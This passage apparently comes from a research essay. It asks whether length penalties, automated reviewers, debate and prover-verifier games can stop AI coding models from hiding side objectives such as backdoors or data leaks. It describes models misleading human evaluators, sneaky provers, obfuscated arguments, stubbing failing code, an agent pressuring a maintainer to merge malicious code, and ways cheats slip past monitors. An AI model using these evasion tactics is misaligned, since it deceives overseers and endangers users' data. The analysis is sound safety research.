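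The choice of tests seems to affect training, but the effect is not well measured. He et al. trained Qwen3-4B twice on about 5,000 problems, changing only the tests. Before training, the model solved 38.5% of 105 new problems at the first attempt. It solved 37.0% after training on TACO's tests and 39.4% after training on HardTests, changes of only one or two problems. The difference between the two trained models was clearer with ten attempts, when the TACO model solved 57.1% and the HardTests model 64.8%.

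The remaining reply is to reward brevity only after a separate check has cleared the solution. Suppose a solution earns $1 - \lambda L$ if it passes the tests and the check, and nothing otherwise. If the check catches a fraction $p$ of cheats, a cheat of length $L_c$ earns on average $(1-p)(1-\lambda L_c)$. An honest solution of length $L_h$ that succeeds with probability $s$ earns $s(1-\lambda L_h)$. Honesty pays better when

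$$p > 1 - s\,\frac{1-\lambda L_h}{1-\lambda L_c}$$

For the order-totalling function, the model nearly always succeeds, so $s$ is about 1. At $\lambda = 0.001$, the fraction on the right is 0.91/0.96, and the check has to catch only about 5% of cheats. At $\lambda = 0.005$ it has to catch 31%, so a heavier penalty needs a better check. On the LeetCode problems, Qwen3-4B initially succeeded about 20% of the time. With $s = 0.2$ and the same lengths, the check would have to catch 81% of cheats even at $\lambda = 0.001$, almost entirely because of the problems' difficulty rather than the penalty.

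This calculation assumes that the check catches cheats at random. If it always misses one cheat, $p$ is zero for that cheat, however good the check is on average, and the model will eventually learn it in training if it ever tries it. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* warns that training against a monitor can lead to evasive behaviour. The check therefore protects the penalty from short cheats that developers already know how to recognise. This is an improvement, but it means developers again need to know what to look for.

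### Small problems as evidence about large ones

Even if the tests are good and a penalised model writes clean, nearly minimal solutions throughout a benchmark, this does not show that the penalty has removed its side objectives. A ten-line function leaves little room to pursue one, with or without a penalty. Even a solution with 50% surplus has only 45 extra tokens, which are too few for the model to use for a side objective.

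Short solutions also need fewer tests. By the earlier estimate, nine tests are enough to make a lookup table longer than an honest function of 90 tokens. With answers of the same size, an honest program of 9,000 tokens would need about 900 tests. A larger program can therefore have many more tests than a benchmark problem and still have far too few to make the penalty safe.

Benchmark problems also use invented customer data. A model that steals only real data, like the earlier example that acted only on a bank's files, would therefore write the same short, clean code on these problems as a model with no side objective.

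## Why does the defence weaken in large codebases?

A length penalty works only if extra code stands out, and thirty extra tokens stand out far less in a program of 50,000 tokens than in one of 90. A side objective could also do the most harm in large codebases, because they handle real customer data, passwords and network connections.

### What thirty tokens cost

Under the penalty that compares each correct solution with the others in its group, the reward lost by adding 30 tokens to a solution of average length depends on how much the lengths in the group vary. With $\alpha = 0.4$ and a standard deviation of 50 tokens, $z$ rises from 0 to 0.6 and the solution loses about 0.058 of reward. If the standard deviation is 5,000 tokens, $z$ rises to only 0.006 and the loss is about 0.0006.

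If lengths always varied by about 10%, a 500-token function would vary by about 50 tokens and a 50,000-token program by about 5,000. But the variation may grow more slowly than length. In a program made of 100 independent parts, long and short parts partly cancel out, so the standard deviation would be ten times that of a single part, not a hundred times. Real programs probably fall in between, because some choices, such as how to handle errors, affect every part at once.

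| Standard deviation of length | Reward lost for 30 extra tokens | Solutions of each sort needed to see the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 0.058 | 22 |
| 500 tokens | 0.006 | 2,200 |
| 5,000 tokens | 0.0006 | 222,000 |

The last column uses the same standard as before, a difference of twice its standard error. At 50,000 tokens per solution, exposing one habit under the conditions in the bottom row would take about 22 billion tokens of generated code. Many training methods divide the advantages by the spread of rewards, but this doesn't help, because the ordinary variation in length creates that spread.

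The reward that Zhong and colleagues used, which compares the model's edit with a human developer's, weakens in a similar way. Suppose that every test passes and $\alpha = 1$. If the developer changed 200 characters on 10 lines, a model's edit of the same size gets a reward of 0.50. Adding 3 lines and 90 characters lowers the reward to about 0.35. If the developer changed 20,000 characters on 800 lines, the same addition lowers the reward from 0.50 to about 0.498.

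### Why a higher weight doesn't help

A higher penalty per token also applies to the tokens that the task needs. With the plain penalty at $\lambda = 0.001$, a correct program of 50,000 tokens gets a reward of −49, while a 12-token stub that fails every test gets −0.012. The correct program outscores the stub only if $\lambda$ is below about 0.00002, and at that weight 30 extra tokens reduce the reward by 0.0006. Penalising only successful runs leaves the limit in about the same place, because a correct program still has to score above zero to beat a failed one.

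If the model gets partial credit for passing some of the tests, raising the length penalty can lead it to leave out features. Suppose the program has 100 features, each taking 500 tokens and accounting for 1% of the tests. Each feature adds 0.01 to the reward, and at $\lambda = 0.00002$ its length penalty is also 0.01. At any higher weight, the model gains by leaving it out. Restoring the penalty of 0.058 on 30 tokens would take a weight of about 0.0019, at which each feature would add 0.01 to the reward but incur a penalty of 0.97.

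The group-relative penalty avoids this problem because a program that fails its tests gets no reward. But $\alpha$ has to stay below 1, so the penalty for 30 tokens can rise only from 0.0006 to about 0.0015.

With the developer-normalised reward, a higher weight can even reduce the penalty for surplus code. The addition to the 800-line edit raises the ratio $D_m/D_h$ by about 0.8%, and for an edit of the developer's size the reward is most sensitive to this ratio at $\alpha = 1$. At $\alpha = 10$ the addition lowers the reward by only about 0.0007, and a perfect edit earns 0.09. Even $\alpha = 1$ is too high, because a perfect edit then earns less than the model can get by changing nothing, which is about 0.6. The two rewards are equal at $\alpha \approx 0.67$.

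Zhong and colleagues trained at 0.33, and their model still sometimes left out changes the task needed. It often failed when a renamed type or variable had to be changed everywhere it appeared. In one task, the trained model kept the error type `LexError` instead of replacing it with `Reject`, while the untrained model made the simple replacement. A large codebase needs many such edits, because one new name may appear in hundreds of places.

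### How long should a large program be?

Even with a perfectly chosen weight, developers would need some idea of how much code is surplus. Zhu and colleagues could measure this because they had inserted the errors themselves and knew the smallest repair. Zhong and colleagues used the human developer's edit as an estimate, but this requires someone to have already done the task, and the edit may itself contain surplus code. Zhong and colleagues also studied only functions of 20 to 200 lines. They expect the approach to extend to changes across many files, because these consist of many function edits, but they haven't tested it.

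Translating a program into another programming language should be the easiest large case, because the original program provides a reference. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to translate Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from Zig to Rust. Sumner works at Anthropic, which owns Bun, so the account comes from an interested party. The original had 535,496 lines, not counting comments. The translation took 11 days, and the Rust code now has about 780,000 lines.

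The Rust version is therefore about 46% longer, but the extra lines aren't necessarily unnecessary. Rust needs more lines than Zig for some things and fewer for others, the Rust figure may include comments, and the team has kept working on the code since the translation. Even if an expert could predict the right length to within 1%, the uncertainty would be 7,800 lines, which is too large for the total length to reveal three lines that send data to an outsider.

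### How small a serious fault can be

In 2003, Linux developers kept the master copy of the kernel in a system called BitKeeper, and a second copy in CVS for people who preferred that system. Freedom to Tinker's *The Linux Backdoor Attempt of 2003* (2013) recounts how somebody apparently broke into the CVS server and added two lines that looked like a routine error check. One line assigned a value instead of comparing two, so any program that called a certain function in an invalid way would have gained full control of the computer.

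Larry McVoy, whose company made BitKeeper, noticed on 5 November that the change had no link to a record of its approval. According to *Linux kernel development process thwarts subversion attempt*, only the public CVS copy had changed, and the difference between it and the BitKeeper copy exposed the attempt. It was easier to notice that something was wrong than to see what the lines did. Ladd (2003), in *Re: BK2CVS problem*, quotes an exchange in which another developer points out the effect and McVoy replies that he had missed it. Debian's *CVE-2003-1161* records that the altered code never reached a release.

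A length penalty would discourage adding those two lines, but it would discourage a genuine error check in the same place slightly more, because the correct comparison is one character longer.

Apple's 2014 bug was a single repeated line, `goto fail;`, in the code that checks a server's signature when a device opens an encrypted connection. The second copy made the program skip the last part of the check and always report success. *Goto Fail* (2014) explains that, under certain conditions, an attacker in the middle of a connection could read all the traffic. ImperialViolet's *Apple's SSL/TLS bug* (2014) reports that the bug affected OS X 10.9 and at least some versions of iOS 6. Apple released a fix for iOS on 21 February 2014 without giving details, and outsiders soon identified the line in Apple's published source code.

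The iOS SSL flaw was probably an accident, which is also the view given on ImperialViolet. *Was the iOS SSL Flaw Deliberate?* (2014) leaves the question open but reports the security researcher Steve Bellovin's view that the line of code that caused the flaw would have been a clumsy attack.

A length penalty suits this kind of serious fault better than any other, because the line was unnecessary and could not have helped the code pass a test. But the line is only about three tokens long, so in a group whose lengths vary by 5,000 tokens, the penalty for it would be 0.00006. A tool that detects unreachable code would have been a much better defence. ImperialViolet found that two common compilers gave no warning at their usual "all warnings" setting, although one had a separate option for this problem.

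In 2024, two releases of XZ Utils, a compression tool included in many versions of Linux, contained a compiled component that would have let its author run commands on affected computers. A contributor had added it after spending more than two years gaining the maintainer's trust. Andres Freund, a software engineer, discovered it that March while investigating why logins were taking about half a second longer than they should. Much of the added material was outside the ordinary source code, so a penalty on lines of source code would have missed most of it.

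No one noticed that there was too much code in either of the deliberate cases. A missing approval record exposed the two lines in Linux, and slow logins exposed the much larger addition to XZ Utils.

### More code than people can read

These discoveries depended on somebody paying attention, and the amount of code is growing faster than the attention available to check it. The Bun translation added 1,009,272 lines. One person reading ten lines a minute would need about 42 working weeks to get through them. At its peak, the model wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, enough to occupy 130 people reading at that speed.

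Sumner relied on other checks. Two more instances of the model reviewed every line for faults, and Sumner read a lot of the code alongside the original. Bun's existing test suite, which makes more than a million checks, had to pass on every platform before he merged the new code. The translation still introduced 19 known regressions (things that used to work and no longer did), but the team has since fixed them all.

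Most of the regressions came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, Zig's `assert` always runs the expression inside it, while Rust's `debug_assert!` drops the whole expression from release builds. One such expression also added a file to a list that the development server needed, so release builds silently skipped this step. Elsewhere, the translation used a placeholder of 64 where the original had 2,048, which lowered the number of long filenames Bun could handle from 8.4 million to 270,272. Some real projects exceeded the new limit.

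These were mistakes rather than side objectives, but like substitutive side objectives they added almost no code, and more than a million checks missed them.

Sumner's project is unusual, but reviewers also face this pressure in ordinary work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had set a goal of doubling output with AI. It measured output in pull requests, which are changes that developers propose for review. By April 2026 the number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them had grown to only 1.5 times.

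| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |

He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality, and the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. This is mildly reassuring about ordinary bugs but much weaker evidence about side objectives, because developers undo a change only after they notice something wrong with it. The company paid for unlimited use of AI tools and had many new repositories, so other companies may see smaller increases in output.

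Human review appears even less common in public projects. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that AI agents had written for popular repositories and found no recorded review for 61% of them, though maintainers may have read some of these without recording it. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that, averaged across projects, only about a quarter of agents' pull requests involve any human beyond the author.

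It is less clear whether AI-written code takes more work when people do review it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code. A study by He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month and found no difference in the number of rounds, but AI-written changes took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging.

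A length penalty could still help by reducing the amount of code reviewers have to read, as Mo proposes, but this is a more modest aim than preventing a backdoor that nobody looks for.

### Charging each change separately

One reply is that nobody has to apply a length penalty to a whole codebase at once. Programmers build large systems from small changes, and a median pull request of 61 lines is well within the range where a penalty can work.

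Splitting a large edit into separately scored changes can restore most of the penalty. If the 800-line edit is split into 80 changes of 10 lines and 250 characters each, and the surplus 3 lines and 90 characters fall into one of them, that change's reward drops from 0.50 to about 0.37 at $\alpha = 1$, almost as large a drop as for the original small edit. But the training software must keep the 80 rewards separate. If it averages them into a single reward for the whole task, the drop shrinks to 0.0017, no better than before the split.

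Keeping the pieces of a large task separate requires a way to judge each one, but they often don't work until most of the others exist. After the model had translated all 1,448 of Bun's Zig files, none of the new code worked, and a later reorganisation revealed about 16,000 compiler errors. A reward for passing tests would have been zero for every file, however good the translation was. Rewarding files for compiling would have been risky. When Sumner asked the model to get everything to compile, it began replacing functions that had errors with stubs, which a length penalty would have encouraged.

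The defence also depends on who describes the purpose of each change. If the model divides up the work and writes the descriptions, it can list a log message or a data upload as a separate task, and then none of the code counts as surplus. The 2003 attempt to backdoor Linux failed because other people controlled how changes were described. Every change to the master copy came with an explanation and a link to its approval, so a two-line change without them looked wrong before anyone understood what it did.

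### Comparing independent solutions

Developers could estimate the necessary length by having several models write the same program and taking the shortest version that passes the tests. This works for a ten-line function, where good solutions have similar lengths, but the estimate is too rough for a large program. If eight solutions vary in length with a standard deviation of 5,000 tokens, the shortest will on average be about 7,100 tokens below the mean. An average solution would then appear to contain 7,100 surplus tokens even if every line served the task.

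The shortest version may also be short because it leaves something out, such as an input check that no test covers. If every version comes from the same model, they may all contain the same unwanted addition. Using different models reduces this risk, although models trained with similar rewards may still make the same additions. Generating several versions is also expensive. The Bun translation cost around $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, so eight versions would cost about $1.3 million.

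Comparing the text of the versions line by line wouldn't work, because independently written programs differ almost everywhere. The 2003 comparison was decisive because the two copies of Linux should have been identical, so every difference was suspicious. In their study of Rust functions, Zhong and colleagues kept only the model-written versions that overlapped with the original by no more than half, to exclude memorised code, and all of these passed the collected tests. Two correct versions of one function can therefore have little text in common, and the differences add up across a whole program.

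Comparing what the programs do is more promising. If only one of eight versions opens a network connection when it totals orders, developers have good reason to inspect it, whatever its length. The comparison would also catch some substitutive and subtractive side objectives, if the trial inputs trigger them. However, this is a form of testing and does not depend on the length penalty.

### Review that sees the whole repository

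The most practical way to address this weakness is to pair the penalty with an automated reviewer, which can assess what a line means as well as how long it is. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) describes the reviewer that OpenAI trained as part of its Codex coding models. In most earlier attempts, the reviewing model was given only the changed lines, perhaps with a little surrounding code. GPT-5 caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms when OpenAI gave it access to the whole repository and let it run code. Further training for code review improved the results.

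Access to the repository helps a reviewer detect side objectives because the same line can be harmless in one program and dangerous in another. A reviewer that sees only the changed lines can't tell whether a check missing from them exists elsewhere, or whether the address in a network call belongs to the company. In Sumner's examples, the reviewing model saw only the change. It still caught serious memory errors, but the regressions that got through often depended on how the rest of the program used the changed line.

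The length penalty and the reviewer could also support each other. Trębacz and colleagues tested the reviewer on known bugs, with different limits on how much it could reason. With tighter limits, it missed more bugs, and its performance fell faster on code written by Codex than on code written by people. If a length penalty made changes shorter, the same amount of reasoning would cover more of each change. Nobody seems to have measured how much this would help.

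OpenAI's reviewer was designed for a somewhat different purpose, however. Trębacz and colleagues deliberately let it miss some problems in return for fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a tool that wastes their time. They want the comments with the highest expected value. For a comment that is right with probability $p$, that value is

$$pS - V - (1-p)F$$

where $S$ is the cost that catching a real bug saves, $V$ is the cost of having a person check the comment, and $F$ is the damage that a false alarm does.

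Suppose checking a comment takes an hour and a false alarm does another half hour's worth of damage. A comment with a 20% chance of identifying a bug that would do five hours' worth of damage scores 1 − 1 − 0.4 = −0.4, so the reviewer should not make it. A comment with a 2% chance of identifying a data leak that would do 1,000 hours' worth of damage scores 20 − 1 − 0.49, about 18.5, so it is well worth making. Reporting unlikely sabotage can therefore be worthwhile under this formula, but only if the reviewer recognises how much damage the sabotage could do, and a reviewer trained mostly on ordinary bugs may not.

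False alarms matter less in training than in use because no human has to read them. Trębacz and colleagues recommend separate reviewers for the two, with the training reviewer tuned to catch as many mistakes as possible. A developer combining review with a length penalty in training would want the training reviewer. But if it flags too much harmless code, the model may learn to write whatever the reviewer accepts, and Trębacz and colleagues warn of overly cautious or stylised output.

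The evidence about what the reviewer catches is also limited to problems that somebody has recognised. The reasoning-limit test used bugs that people had already confirmed. In use, the reviewer comments on 36% of the pull requests that Codex's cloud version writes entirely on its own, and 46% of those comments lead the author to change the code, compared with 53% of comments on human-written pull requests. These figures show that many of its comments are useful, but they don't measure how often it misses a side objective that no one else has found either.

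The reviewer and the code generator use the same underlying model. If that model had an aim of its own, it might write code that its reviews would pass. Trębacz and colleagues watch for this by comparing how often the reviewer finds problems in Codex's code and in human code, and so far they see no sign that the reviewer has become less effective. They acknowledge that this is an indirect measure. A reviewer from another company would reduce the risk of a shared aim, though it could miss some of the same problems if it were trained on similar data.

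Human reviewers may meanwhile become less careful. Trębacz (2025), in a talk also called *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, says that people at OpenAI have already begun to treat a clean automated review as a sign that code is safe to deploy. She also says she dismissed some of the automated reviewer's comments on her own code and realised they were right only after investigating for an hour. Few people will spend an hour on a comment when their share of pull requests has doubled, and after a clean review there is no comment to investigate.

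## What happens when the solution includes an argument that is hard to judge?

A reviewer who doubts the order-totalling function can ignore everything the model wrote about it and run it on more orders. Many useful solutions can't be checked this way. Someone who asks for an experiment design, a security trade-off or an approximation receives a choice and the reasons for it, called the solution's *justification*, and has to accept or reject them together. A persuasive justification can lead a reviewer to accept a bad choice even when the code has no surplus.

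The justification is text the model delivers to the user, so the problems with penalising a model's private reasoning are a separate matter.

### A trial of a checkout page

Suppose the company with the order-totalling function has a new checkout page and asks a model for a program to evaluate it. The program should show the old page to 100,000 visitors and the new one to another 100,000, then recommend one of them. Tests can confirm that it assigns visitors at random and does the arithmetic correctly, but they can't determine what it should count. The model has to choose between

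```python
successes = count(orders, "placed")
```

and

```python
successes = count(orders, "kept")
```

where a kept order is one that the customer hasn't returned within 30 days.

The model chooses placed orders. Its justification is that returns take a month to come in, that the return rate has been steady for years, and that counting placed orders gives the company an answer four weeks sooner. All of this is true. But the new page makes it easy to order two of something by accident, and the full results look like this:

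| | Old page | New page |
|---|---|---|
| Orders placed | 5,000 | 5,600 |
| Orders returned | 500 | 1,300 |
| Orders kept | 4,500 | 4,300 |

The program recommends the new page, which loses the company 200 sales for every 100,000 visitors.

If the same model designed the new page and was rewarded in training whenever developers adopted its work, the choice of placed orders could serve a side objective. An honest model that hadn't thought of accidental orders might write the same line and give the same reasons. The side objective is substitutive, so a penalty on code length has no effect on it. Nobody knows how the new page affects returns until the trial has run, so more testing of the program wouldn't help either, and the reviewer can judge the choice only by the argument given for it.

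A model can apply pressure as well as give reasons. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that an AI agent had pressed a maintainer to accept malicious code.

### Charging for the argument

Developers could try to discourage persuasion by charging for the justification as well as the code. Let $J$ be the score from 0 to 1 that a judge gives the whole solution, $A$ the number of tokens in the justification, and $\mu$ the reward that each of those tokens costs:

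$$R = J - \lambda L - \mu A$$

As with surplus code, the model gains from an extra passage only if it adds more reward per token than the length penalty $\mu$ subtracts. Suppose an honest justification for counting kept orders includes 150 tokens on why accidental orders matter, and this explanation raises $J$ by 0.10. The model gains by including it if $\mu$ is below about 0.00067. A misleading justification might include 100 tokens of irrelevant sales statistics that raise $J$ by 0.05, which benefits the model only if $\mu$ is below 0.0005. If $\mu$ is between these two values, the model would get more reward by leaving out the statistics and keeping the explanation.

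Suppose the misleading justification replaces the statistics with the claim that most large retailers use this method. The claim takes ten tokens and also raises $J$ by 0.05. Discouraging it requires a $\mu$ above 0.005, but at 0.005 the honest explanation already incurs a penalty of 0.75 and gains only 0.10. A $\mu$ small enough to preserve the steps that the judge needs therefore also allows the misleading claim.

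The penalty first removes whatever raises the judge's score least per token, which isn't necessarily the misleading part. A confident assertion can be very short, while an explanation that lets the judge check something is usually longer. Cancelling the effect of the "correct code" comment on GPT-4o takes a penalty of 0.03 per token. At that rate, the 150-token explanation would have to raise $J$ by 4.5 to offset its own penalty, but $J$ can't exceed 1. A fixed word limit has much the same problem, because assertions and explanations count towards the same limit.

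If an honest and a misleading solution have equally long code and equally long justifications, the penalties cancel:

$$R_{\text{misleading}} - R_{\text{honest}} = J_{\text{misleading}} - J_{\text{honest}}$$

No value of $\mu$ can separate them. Which one training favours depends entirely on the judge.

### Judges that prefer long answers

The judge's score may rise with length. If a judge adds $b$ to the score for every extra token, whatever its content, the length penalty $\mu$ discourages padding only if it exceeds $b$.

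Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, found that reward correlated strongly with answer length (0.55 to 0.72) in reward models trained on three datasets: general questions, technical questions, and conversations. On general questions, reinforcement learning increased the average answer length from 100 to 230 tokens. When the researchers compared answers of similar length, only 2% of the improvement in reward remained.

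Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded answers for being close to a target length. On general questions, language models standing in for human raters preferred the resulting answers to those of the untrained model 56% of the time, compared with 58% for answers from a model trained with the real reward model. The researchers acknowledge that these raters may also favour length.

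One of their attempted remedies closely resembles the penalty $\mu A$:

$$R' = J + \left(1 - \frac{A}{N}\right)\sigma$$

$J$ is the reward model's score, $A$ is the length of the answer, $N$ is a maximum length and $\sigma$ is the recent spread of the scores, so each token lowers the reward by $\sigma/N$. With this penalty, training failed to raise the reward on either kind of question. The penalty worked on conversations, where it shortened the average answer from 94 tokens to 72, but the simulated raters preferred the penalised answers to the unpenalised ones only 44% of the time.

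Removing the bias from the reward model was also difficult. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the data on general questions so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones, the correlation with length fell from 0.72 to −0.13. But the reward model's accuracy in predicting which answer people preferred also fell, from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. The original model seems to have learned mainly to favour longer answers. Another change to the training data roughly halved the correlation without reducing accuracy.

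Length bias varies widely among more recent judges. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that three of five judges favoured answers padded with filler, while GPT-4o was close to neutral and Claude slightly preferred the shorter answers. When the shorter answer was incomplete, all five usually chose the longer one, so they could recognise useful length. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) compared judges with humans and measured a bias towards longer responses of 11.3 points for GPT-4o-mini and 9.9 for Llama 3.3 70B. Two smaller models favoured long responses about two points less than humans did.

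A judge biased towards brevity already penalises length, so adding $\mu$ would make the model leave out even more of what the judge needs. Developers therefore have to measure their own judge's bias before choosing $\mu$, and again if they change judges.

Correcting a judge's length bias doesn't reliably remove it. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports correlations of 0.27 to 0.37 between length and reward even in models trained to have no length bias. A further correction to the scores raised the highest of these to 0.44. Some correlation is reasonable because a longer answer may be better, which makes it harder to work out how much to remove.

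### Evaluators misled by trained models

Human judges are not a safe alternative. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how rewarding a model for looking right affects human judgement. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual way to train a model on human ratings or a substitute for them.

For the programming part, Wen and colleagues began with a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek coding model and problems from APPS. They didn't have enough human ratings to train a reward model, so they watched how people judged programs in a pilot study. Because the evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, the researchers gave the model a reward of 1 for passing the two easiest tests for a problem and 0 otherwise. This reward agreed with human judgements almost as well as the humans agreed with each other.

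Ten students with Python experience then judged programs written before and after this training, without knowing which were which. They had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. The researchers knew the right verdicts from the full APPS tests, which average 34 per problem.

A second part of the study is closer to the checkout trial. A small Llama model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and wrote an argument for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. Wen and colleagues trained this model twice, once with a reward model built from careful judgements of similar arguments and once with a reward model built from general chat preferences.

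| Task and reward | Judgements that were wrong, before and after training | Wrong outputs that evaluators approved, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Programming, two easy tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| Questions, careful judgements | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |

Evaluators' approval of the programs rose by 14.3 percentage points after training, while the share that were correct hardly changed. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so the rise wasn't due to less effort. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's program passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test.

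The trained model's wrong programs also had fewer helper functions (small named functions that each do one part of the work) and more branches and nested loops. This made them harder to understand, so the evaluators relied more on their own tests, which the model had become good at passing.

It might seem that a length penalty would counteract this, but fewer helper functions need not mean longer code. Consider a helper for the order-totalling function:

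```python
def owed(order):
    return order["price"] * order["quantity"]
```

If the program calls the helper `owed` once, putting the multiplication directly in the loop is shorter, so a length penalty favours that version. If the program needs the same calculation in five places, the helper probably saves tokens. A program can also pack many branches into a few lines, so complex control flow isn't tied to length. Wen and colleagues didn't test a length penalty, so its effect on these programs is unknown.

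In the question-answering part of the study, the trained models contradicted themselves less, invented more believable evidence and quoted selectively from the passage. A length penalty might discourage some invented evidence, but an argument doesn't need extra words to be consistent.

The programming result comes from one small model and ten evaluators, and its statistical support is modest ($p = 0.049$). The reward was also much weaker than a full set of tests. When Wen and colleagues trained the model on all the tests, it became more accurate and misled people far less. This suggests that developers should improve the reward where they can, but no complete set of tests exists for a justified choice such as the one in the checkout trial.

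Detecting this kind of misleading output is hard as well. Wen and colleagues tried a detection method based on a model's internal activity. It had identified deliberately planted code flaws almost perfectly in another model, but it did little better than guessing on the model they trained.

### Flaws that nobody can locate

A judge should be harder to mislead when given more time or when an expert opponent points out mistakes. In *debate*, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, one AI model defends an answer and another attacks it. They narrow their disagreement until a person can settle it without understanding the whole problem.

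For example, one model might submit a large change to a program, and a second model might claim that a function returns the wrong value. The first model traces the calculation, the second disputes what a library function does, and the first cites that function's documentation. If the second model replies that the company runs a different version of the library, the judge only has to look up the version number. This would help when there is far more code than people can read.

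*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes debates about physics problems, with human debaters and judges, that revealed a weakness Barnes and Christiano couldn't fix. A dishonest debater can often build a long argument with a fatal error that neither side can find. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is wrong, so some step must be wrong, but can only say that each step has a small chance of being the bad one. Barnes and Christiano call this the *obfuscated arguments problem*.

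They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a number of 617 digits that nobody has publicly factored. A fast test can establish that a number has smaller factors without finding them. The honest debater presents the test result and a proof that the test works. The dishonest debater chooses some number $X$ and argues:

1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor less than $X$.
2. RSA-2048 has no prime factor greater than $X$.

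At least one line must be false, but an honest debater who could always identify a false line could also factor the number. If the dishonest debater divides each range into smaller ones, almost every range the judge examines will contain no factor.

Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to defeat debate, because the judge could learn to distrust arguments that depend on a notoriously hard problem. The physics arguments were harder to recognise. To construct one, a debater chooses a claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater argues that this claim supports the answer, then repeats the process for the claim itself. The debater doesn't need to know which claims are false. Barnes and Christiano report that they could construct such an argument for every physics question they were studying, though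 they hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the errors.

Shortening the argument doesn't solve the problem because a short argument can still be hard to check. The argument about RSA-2048 is only two lines long, and the honest proof that the test works would be much longer, so a length penalty would favour the dishonest argument.

Code raises the same difficulty. Suppose a model claims that a program of 200 modules has no security hole, and writes one line per module stating that it is safe. A break-in has shown that a hole exists, but nobody knows where. A reviewer who inspects five modules chosen at random has a 2.5% chance of finding it. An honest model could write the same 200 lines about a program that was safe. Replacing them with "every module is safe" would greatly reduce $A$, but the reviewer would still have 200 modules to inspect.

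Honest arguments can also be unavoidably long. Barnes and Christiano wrote out parts of two honest physics arguments; one had more than 20 steps and the other around 30. If all 30 steps of an argument must be right and errors are independent, a judge needs about 99.65% confidence in each step to be 90% sure of the conclusion. Combining the steps into ten lowers the required confidence to about 98.95% per step, but each step then covers three times as much of the argument.

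Brevity helps when it removes padding and leaves steps the judge can check completely. Barnes and Christiano think we can trust an argument if it is small enough for someone to find a single flaw, or robust enough to remain correct unless it has many flaws. A length penalty encourages arguments that are small enough to check only if the judge rejects any step that is too large to check. It does not encourage robustness, because a second, independent line of evidence adds tokens.

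### Training explanations to be checkable

Some researchers have tried to train models directly to write solutions that are easy to check. In a *prover-verifier game*, a prover writes solutions and a weaker verifier judges them. Ideally, the verifier accepts all the prover's correct solutions and rejects every wrong one, including those that a similar model writes to deceive it.

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, trained models from the GPT-4 family to play this game on primary-school maths problems. In its "helpful" role, the prover tried to write correct, convincing solutions, and in its "sneaky" role, it tried to write wrong solutions that were equally convincing. In each round, the researchers trained a new verifier on solutions from the original model and the earlier rounds, then trained the prover against it.

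The helpful prover's reward differs from $J - \mu A$. A solution with an above-average convincingness score received that score if it was correct and the negative of that score if it was wrong. Solutions with below-average scores received −1. Persuasion was therefore rewarded only when the answer was right, whatever the solution's length.

Kirchner and colleagues first trained a prover for correctness alone. Its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible, although most of the answers were right. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate. After training with the game, the helpful prover's solutions were about as easy to judge as those of the original model, and more of them were correct.

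A length penalty might have shortened the unintelligible solutions, but they could still have been hard to read, like the one-line order-totalling function.

Kirchner and colleagues also tried rewarding the prover only for convincing the verifier, which amounts to maximising $J$ with no penalties. They ended each round when fewer than 20% of the solutions were correct. Retraining the verifier on these failures generally made it harder to fool, but a pilot study found no clear improvement in people's ability to judge the solutions. The pilot study had design flaws, so its result is weak evidence.

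Unlike a length penalty, the game trains the judge on wrong solutions designed to look right, so the judge may learn to distinguish an honest argument from a misleading one of equal length. But the game also lowers accuracy, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a *legibility tax*. Kim and Lee (2026) report in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* that the model from the 2024 game solved about 60% of the problems, compared with 80% for a model trained only for correctness.

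The verifier's size also affected the results. Verifiers with about a thousandth of the prover's training compute worked, while those with a ten-thousandth led to unstable training. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard for people to judge. The researchers don't rule out poor training settings as the cause.

Training also requires a known right answer for every problem. For the checkout trial, the right answer isn't yet known when the model writes the program. Developers could train the model on past trials whose long-term results are known and hope that it also writes checkable justifications for new trials. Kirchner and colleagues studied only primary-school maths, so they have no evidence that it would.

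### Separating the solver from the explainer

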